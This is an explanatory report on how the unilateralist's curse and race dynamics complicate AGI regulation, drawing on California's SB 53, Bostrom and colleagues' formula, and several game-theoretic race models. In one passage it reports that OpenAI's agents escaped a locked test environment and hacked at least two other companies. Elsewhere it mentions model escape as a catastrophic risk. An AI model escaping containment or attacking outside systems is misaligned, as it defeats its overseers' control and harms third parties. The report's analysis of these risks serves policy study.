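# How the unilateralist's curse makes AGI harder to regulate and to debate

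## What regulating AGI involves and who can act alone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Researchers disagree about how close any existing system comes to it, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and governments are arguing over whether and how to control their efforts. When any member of a group can do something alone, the most optimistic member's judgment tends to decide for everyone. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, is one explanation of why the argument over AGI goes badly. Where the curse applies depends on what there is to regulate and which parties can change the outcome without anyone else's agreement.

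### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary a little. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an explainer in The Indian Express, describes it as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, a slightly higher bar than matching them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. Policy writing often treats the two as the same. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes "AGI or 'superintelligence'" as a single prize that the United States and China are competing for.

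An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. A training run is the long computation that adjusts those weights, and for the most capable models it uses many thousands of specialised chips. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its day.

Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. As computing gets cheaper, the fixed threshold will match the ordinary meaning of "frontier" less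 well. The legislators also acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Deployment means making a model available to other people. California's definition excludes giving a model to an outside tester and using it inside the company that built it. The exclusion for internal use is broad. According to The Indian Express, the models behind a recent speed-up in research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were internal and unreleased. California covers internal use separately. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes.

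A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which it can later withdraw. Trade press coverage in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a release of each kind in a single week of November 2026. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, to security customers it had approved. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released a lower-cost model with open weights.

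### What a regulator can control

Training is the earliest point at which a government can step in. A Californian bill from the 2023–2024 session, which never became law, would have imposed duties on a developer before it began the initial training of a model, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The practical way to control training is through hardware, since a frontier run needs so many advanced chips that it is hard to hide. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium. They also list as an open question how the amount of computing a frontier model needs is changing. If that amount falls far enough, governments will no longer be able to control training by counting chips.

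Rules on release come later and are easier to write. In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The California Legislature defined the risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. These rules require disclosure, but the developer does not have to wait for anyone's approval before deploying.

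A government can also try to withdraw a model after its release. Pritchard (2026), in *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*, reported that the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June. The report deserves some caution because it appeared in a minor outlet and Pritchard noted that parts of the story were contested.

Security rules aim to stop model weights and training methods from leaking or being stolen. Barnett and Scher treat these as separate problems, which is sensible because weights are a very large file, while an engineer may be able to memorise a training method. Large developers in California must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must also report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts as one only when it results in death or injury, so a theft that has not yet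 hurt anybody need not be reported under that heading.

Third-party audits let outsiders examine a company from the inside, but California's legislators left them optional. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that earlier proposals would have mandated these audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, and that the final act requires neither. On audits, the act requires only that large developers describe how they use outside assessors.

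Anthropic agreed to a voluntary audit in 2026, when four researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at the company examining how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly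 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) compares METR with bank examiners, whose independence is much better protected than that of METR, which needs Anthropic's permission for access.

The last kind of control is an international limit, under which states agree to cap or stop certain work and check on one another. Barnett and Scher want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development, and at some point to use it to halt frontier work worldwide. They think the halt might have to last decades. Checks between states are hard to agree on. In Chatham House's view, China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

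### Who can act alone

"Alone" here means without the consent of the other companies, states or people affected. A legislature needs a majority and a company needs its managers' approval, but neither needs the consent of its rivals.

A company can decide alone to start a training run, release a model, publish its weights, or turn an auditor away. According to Chatham House, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI outside China's state-directed laboratories, in opaque and largely unregulated settings. A company can also hold back alone, as some did in 2026, but it can't make others do the same. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down while METR was at his company measuring how much faster its work had become, according to a news agency report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid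 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A state has more options. It can subsidise developers or build a national project, which Barnett and Scher describe as a race for unilateral control over AI worldwide. It can also sabotage a rival's project, threaten to do so, or decline to sign an agreement. Either the United States or China can make an agreement largely ineffective by staying out, because most frontier developers are based in those two countries. At the United Nations, more states can weaken an agreement because the organisation works by consensus, and Chatham House warns that its talks on AI may sink to the lowest common denominator. Most other governments can't stop the development of a frontier model, but they can compete to host developers.

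A legislature can pass a law that changes what developers within its reach must do, or it can block one, often by never bringing the bill to a vote. It can also limit what others can do. In the same act that created its disclosure duties, the California Legislature barred the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules of their own on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

A single employee with the right access can also publish a model's weights, a training method or evidence of danger, which are very different acts. California protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with responsibility inside the company. The law does not list posting the same material on the internet as a protected disclosure. Every person with access can act alone, so two of the regulator's aims conflict. Embedding outside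 auditors lets more people see the risks, but it also increases the number who could leak the methods.

### What can be taken back

Some of these acts are reversible. A company can resume a service it paused, and a legislature can amend a bad law. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, if it happened as Pritchard described, seems to have been temporary, since METR gave the same model to participants in an experiment it published in November.

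A developer can't take back published weights, because each download is a complete working copy and the developer can't find them all. Published methods can't be taken back either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had cut so much from METR's assessment because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Readers may suspect that the commercial reason weighed more than the safety one, and nobody outside the company can tell. But unlike publication, the cuts can be reversed, because Anthropic can still publish the missing pages if it changes its mind.

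Many acts can be only partly reversed. A government that refuses a treaty can sign it later, but by then developers will have trained several more generations of models. It can cancel a subsidy, but the data centres it funded will remain. A company can delete the weights from a training run it regrets, though its engineers will remember how they trained the model.

So mistakes do not even out. A developer that wrongly withholds a model loses some time but can correct the error when it faces the same choice again a few months later, whereas one that wrongly publishes a model settles the matter for everyone. A model stays unpublished only if the decision goes against publishing every time the question comes up.

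### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The main reason is that AI now seems to be speeding up its own development. In its November 5 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, reported a small pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The pilot covered one task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and the note had less review than METR's full reports.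 If the acceleration is real, lawmakers have less time than they planned for, and each company has a stronger reason to think that the next few months matter.

Informed people interpret this evidence very differently. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. Mother Jones, which reported the remark, calls that an outlier even among those who worry about extinction, most of whom think in terms of years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real research work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch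 AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Better measurement may not settle the disagreement soon, because capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The disagreement can do damage even if none of these people is careless or dishonest. Suppose that twenty well-meaning developers could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and that nineteen conclude after honest study that they should not. The twentieth studies the question just as honestly, is slightly more hopeful, and publishes. The model is then public, just as it would be if all twenty had been reckless. The rest of this report is about how this can happen when most of the parties are cautious and well meaning, and what anyone could do about it.

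## The unilateralist's curse and what it assumes

The example of the twenty developers follows one in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), in which twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that spraying would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost a degree.

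Bostrom and colleagues also give a real case. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The example is imperfect because Austin wanted the rabbits partly for hunting, and Bostrom and colleagues are interested in people who care only about the common good. They claim that such people, each acting on their own judgment, will still do harmful things too often.

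### The formula

Suppose N parties could each, acting alone, take an initiative that would affect everyone, such as publishing the weights of a particular model. The initiative's true value, V*, counts its effects on everybody and is positive if the world would be better off and negative if worse. Nobody knows V*. Each party has only an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, d. The errors are independent of one another, and each is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. Each party acts if its estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

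Suppose V* is negative. A party then acts only if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, that is, if d is greater than −V*. F describes how the errors are spread: F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. So F(−V*) is the probability that one party correctly holds back. Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N parties hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. P, the probability that at least one party acts, is whatever remains:

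P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In their examples, Bostrom and colleagues use errors with a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the unit of value is the size of a typical error. If V* is −1, the initiative does harm equal to one typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single party acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party acts rises quickly as more parties become able to act.

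| Parties able to act alone | Chance that at least one acts, V* = −1 | Chance that at least one acts, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% with four parties when V* is −1. The formula gives 49.9% for four parties, so passing 50% takes five, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

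The last column also gives the chance of a mistake if everyone's errors were halved, because halving the errors has the same effect as doubling the harm. For five parties, better information would therefore cut the chance from 58% to 11%, which is a good reason to pay for careful testing of AI models. But if cheaper computing then raised the number of capable parties from five to twenty, the chance would go back up to 37%.

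Adding parties always raises the risk, with one exception. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove, in an endnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the probability P that someone acts approaches certainty as the number of parties N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm is larger than that maximum. In that case, no member of the group could misjudge the harm badly enough to act. Few people would say this is true of AGI.

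### Why the most hopeful estimate decides

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions, called the winner's curse. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner has probably overpaid. With five normally distributed estimates, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and with twenty it is 1.87. An overpaying bidder loses their own money, whereas a party that wrongly goes ahead with a harmful initiative imposes the loss on everyone.

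Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem gives the opposite result for majority votes. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If five parties judge an initiative with V* of −1, a majority would wrongly approve it about 3% of the time. With the same information, the same five would have a 58% chance of a harmful mistake if each were free to act.

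### When everyone must agree

The curse can also block good initiatives. Suppose V* is +1 and the initiative goes ahead only if all five parties agree. Each party refuses if its estimate is below zero, which happens 16% of the time. All five agree only 42% of the time, so the initiative fails 58% of the time, the same figure as before.

The figures match because one party can also block an initiative alone. Refusing an initiative worth +1 has a value of −1, so one can put the refusal into the formula as the harmful act. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same curse with the sign reversed. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but think others may come from honest disagreement about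 the common good.

For AGI, the two versions can describe the same event. A worldwide halt works only if every capable developer stops, so a developer that keeps building also spoils the halt, and counting these as separate risks would be a mistake. A treaty to enforce the halt adds another risk, because a different group has to agree to it. If the United States and China both had to ratify a treaty worth +1, and each honestly followed its own estimate, the treaty would fail 29% of the time even if neither government considered its own advantage.

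### What the disputed initiative is

None of this establishes whether V* is negative for AGI, which depends on the specific initiative. Here the initiative is building AGI before anyone can make it safe. Someone who expects AGI to do enormous good eventually can still think that building it next year would be a disaster. V* is therefore the value of building early relative to building later, and any good AGI would do in the meantime counts in favour of building early.

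Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI. The options included "never", but most of the AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". The safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey is weak evidence about safety researchers in general. It does show that some of them want to delay AGI without banning it permanently.

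The sign of V* is uncertain even for the narrower initiative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Median estimates for human extinction were often around 5%. These figures don't determine the sign of V*, because one person could find a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable while another could accept it for the benefits.

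The most common objection is that the curse does harm only if the initiative does. If V* is +1 and any of five parties can act, the chance that none of them does is about one in 10,000, while a single decision-maker would wrongly refuse 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues agree that having many parties able to act is an advantage when the initiative is good. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas, with exceptions such as sharing weapons technology.

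The objection is correct if one is confident enough that V* is positive. Suppose V* is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Five parties who are each free to act then produce an average result of +0.21, while a single decision-maker with equally good information produces +0.34. The five do better only if the probability that V* is positive is above about 73%. The required confidence is higher if the harm would be larger than the benefit but no easier to recognise.

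A person who is 90% sure that building AGI soon would be good has little reason to worry about the curse, at least if the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit, though their 90% estimate might itself be wrong. A person who is 60% sure should worry, even though they think AGI is probably worth building.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AGI

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good. AI companies also want revenue and governments want power, so this is plainly not true of everyone. Without the assumption, the percentages in the table no longer apply, but one willing party is still enough for an action to happen, and a party that expects to profit will probably be more willing to act than its honest estimate of the common good would make it. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* therefore went too far in concluding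 that, without the assumption, there is no longer any reason to expect too much unilateral action.

There is also some evidence that much of the disagreement is honest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. Out of 9,182 pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, 82% contradicted each other, and the differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values mattered less here than in the debate over AI companions. This is roughly the kind of disagreement the curse requires, in which people want the same thing but disagree about what will bring it about. But podcast guests know that the public is listening, and Koçak and colleagues caution that what speakers say need not match their private reasoning.

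The model also assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. Many people at AI companies would reject this, because they think AGI would be safer in their hands than in a rival's. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) shows that this belief gives a developer an additional reason to go first, called the saviour premium. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 70%. If a catastrophe would do harm D, the premium is 0.2 × D. The premium grows with D, so the developers who are most frightened of AGI have the strongest reason to hurry.

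Tan's model describes a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan presents it as a formal version of the curse. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, a party that correctly sees that an initiative is harmful does not pursue it. Tan's developer can know that AGI is dangerous and build it anyway, because it is comparing its own AGI with a rival's. Better information would therefore help in their model but might not in Tan's.

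The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool, think catastrophic risks are overstated, and believe we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

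Suppose five developers belong to two such blocs, and everyone within a bloc has the same estimate. There are then only two independent estimates, and the chance that someone goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 falls from 58% to 29%. This exaggerates the effect, because Field's clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to go together, some with correlations of only about 0.25, and most of the respondents were academics rather than people who run AI companies. If the errors of every pair of developers had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 41%, so the curse would be weaker than in the standard figures but still serious.

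Agreement is also less informative when people's opinions are correlated. Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so the majority view is one person's opinion repeated. If nineteen developers refuse to publish a model because they all trust the same expert, the twentieth has heard only one argument against publishing.

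An error that everyone shares is a separate problem. Suppose a faulty safety test that everyone relies on makes an initiative look one unit better than it is. If V* is −1, the estimates are centred on zero. A single party would act half the time, and the chance that at least one of five acts is 97%. A majority vote would not help much, since the majority would also be wrong half the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out in the 2013 version that this kind of optimism is unrelated to the curse, because it would mislead a party even if there were no others. If the shared error were the only one, the number of parties would make no difference.

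The curse also assumes that one act is enough to cause the harm. This fits open weights well, as in the example of the twenty developers. Whether it fits building AGI is less clear, and two of the podcast guests disagree about it. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero, argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, that no single party will keep a decisive lead, and that people will develop countermeasures as they always have. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, replies in effect that an existential failure, unlike a cybersecurity failure, leaves no second chance. If LeCun is right, others can contain the damage one reckless developer does. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form of the curse remains when people can undo an act, because undoing it wastes resources and they may not notice the harm in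 time.

The risk also depends on how many parties can act, not on how many have an opinion. Only a few developers can afford a frontier training run, but many more could publish a method that made such runs cheaper. Developers also face the choice again with each new model. Five developers who each decide four times, with independent errors each time, are equivalent to twenty who decide once, and the chance of at least one mistake is 97%. Real errors carry over from one decision to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but still above the 58% for five developers who each decide once.

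Finally, the formula assumes that each party simply follows its own estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, shows that fully rational parties would not. Suppose several researchers decide separately whether to publish a risky paper, and one of them thinks publication would be good. Her decision matters only if all the others stay silent, presumably because they think publication would be bad, and that gives her a reason to doubt her own judgment. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent regardless, she learns nothing from their silence and should trust her judgment after all. The solution is for each researcher who favours publishing to do so only some of the time.

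If fifteen researchers each judge papers correctly 75% of the time, and think publishing a harmful paper is as serious a mistake as withholding a good one, each researcher in favour of publishing should do so with a probability of about 15%. The post's formulas then give a 43% chance that someone publishes a harmful paper, compared with 99% if everyone in favour publishes, but also an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good one.

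It is unclear whether real AI developers would reason like this. The post cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms bidding in US federal auctions were impressively rational. Those firms bid repeatedly and paid for their own mistakes, so they had the chance and the motive to learn. A developer deciding whether to build AGI would have had no practice, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can do the necessary calculation, and their principle of conformity includes simpler rules for those who can't.

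### Where institutions already cope

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked how often it matters in practice. Armstrong, who had written a technical report on the same problem at Oxford in 2012, argued that institutions already manage the curse in many areas, often without anyone having heard of it. He thought a single city was unlikely to start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because international negotiations would get in the way, and negotiators would share information and compare estimates.

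In Armstrong's best example, a researcher's computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development, even though many competitors are running similar searches and the most hopeful of them will be the one to go ahead. Later stages exist to find side effects, so stopping at the first sign of them would achieve little. Similarly, a market economy needs people to start businesses that most others expect to fail.

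Armstrong thought the curse deserved attention in three kinds of situation: small chances of extreme harm, areas with too little regulation, and new technologies. There is little data on rare, extreme harms, so people depend on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. In terms of the formula, their errors are large compared with the harm, which is when mistakes are most likely. He wrote that future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, would belong in all three categories.

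Ten years later Armstrong still seems mostly right, though some AI regulation now exists. California's law requires disclosure but no approval before release, so there is nothing like the later stages of a drug trial. He also considered the danger low when a government or manufacturer can quickly correct a mistake. That may be true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not of published weights.

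## How fear of being beaten makes the curse worse

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction, and a bomb of unprecedented power, might be possible. Bostrom and colleagues describe how he at first vowed to tell nobody, because he thought the idea was a threat to mankind. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the bomb.

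Rotblat changed his mind about what would happen if he kept quiet, though apparently not about the bomb itself. The formula for the curse leaves out that judgment, because it assumes each party considers only whether the initiative is good, not whether somebody else will carry it out anyway. Once the parties consider that too, the curse gets worse, and how much worse depends partly on the kind of problem they face.

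### Three problems that look alike

Honest disagreement is enough to cause the curse. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but thought that secrecy did more harm by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. Their reasoning didn't depend on a fear that someone else would publish first.

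In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties need not disagree about anything. Suppose two AI developers can each win customers from the other by skipping three months of safety testing. Each does better by skipping, whether or not the other tests, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested. A promise to test wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

The assurance problem can look the same from outside. Suppose the two developers fear a disaster from an untested model more than they want each other's customers. Each would then rather test, as long as the other does. But a developer that expects the other to skip testing will skip it too, because the danger will exist anyway and testing would lose it customers. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call this a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence is one. It has two stable outcomes, one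 where both test and one where both skip, because in each case neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both skip.

A party's conduct gives some clues about which problem it is in, above all when its rivals stop.

| Problem | If its rivals verifiably stop, a party... | If it learns that the initiative is more harmful than it thought, a party... |
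|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | carries on, because it thinks the initiative is good | stops, if it now thinks the harm exceeds the good |
| Prisoner's dilemma | carries on, because it now gains even more | carries on, unless the harm to itself exceeds the gain |
| Assurance problem | stops | stops, if it expects the others to stop |

Public statements are weaker evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatures fit an assurance problem just as well. People in either situation would want a binding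 rule because they prefer mutual restraint to a race. The two situations differ in what happens when a rule is weak and nobody is checking, and a petition can't test that. The signatories were also employees, and their managers may have different incentives.

OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment that month and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. The pause suggests that the companies are not in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where nobody would pause alone. But a breach of this kind also threatens OpenAI directly, so the pause may have been in its own interest whatever its rivals did.

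It matters whether the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem, because an assurance problem is easier to solve. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019), which uses the older name "stag hunt" for an assurance problem, points out that any change to the payoffs or rules that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, though a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, each side's belief that the other will hold back can be enough to prevent a race, so persuading everyone that they are in a prisoner's dilemma may destroy the only thing that was preventing one.

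### How much caution rivals give up

So far this report has treated caution as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much of it competing teams would give up. In the model, n teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

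Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in skill usually decide the race.

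Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s × e, and the gain is ε × s × e/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

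Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. Enmity and the number of teams are both below the line, so increasing either makes the winner less safe. Enmity has this effect because it makes losing worse. The number of teams matters because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to spoil by cutting corners, while the gain from cutting them is as large as ever.

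Information makes things worse again. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones know that they can win only by taking risks. If every team knows every capability, the best team needs only to stay ahead of the second-best, and its safety is its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

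| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams can slightly reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. When µ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own, though it is safest if they know none, including their own.

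The result about information is the most surprising, but a newer model points the other way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

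The two models reach different conclusions because they treat time differently. In the 2013 model, each team decides once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead it to cut more corners. In the 2026 model, firms keep watching each other, and each holds back partly because its rivals would notice a sprint and respond. AI developers release new models every few months and can change course in between, so the 2026 model seems closer to how they compete now. The 2013 model may still describe the final stretch of a race, when nobody expects to have time to respond. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up could push rivals to cut corners, because it shows how close they are, but it could also help them hold back, because it lets them see what Anthropic is doing. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the race they think is left.

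A team can feel some enmity without hating its rival, if it sincerely believes AI would do less good in the rival's hands. But enmity can also involve hatred. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from other researchers that officials could revive the Cold War logic of "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan means an enmity above 1, where a team prefers disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues left that case out of their model.

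### Whether to race at all

For governments the choice may be simpler. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model it in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, from the added risk of catastrophe.

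If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. The situation is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When c is larger, it is an assurance problem, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Some invented numbers show the difference. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth 2 before the cost. One country's expected payoffs are then:

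| Cost of added risk | Both keep to baseline | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. So both accelerate and get 5 each, though they would get 6 each if neither did. When c is 3, neither country gains by accelerating first, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, because it gets 3 instead of 1.

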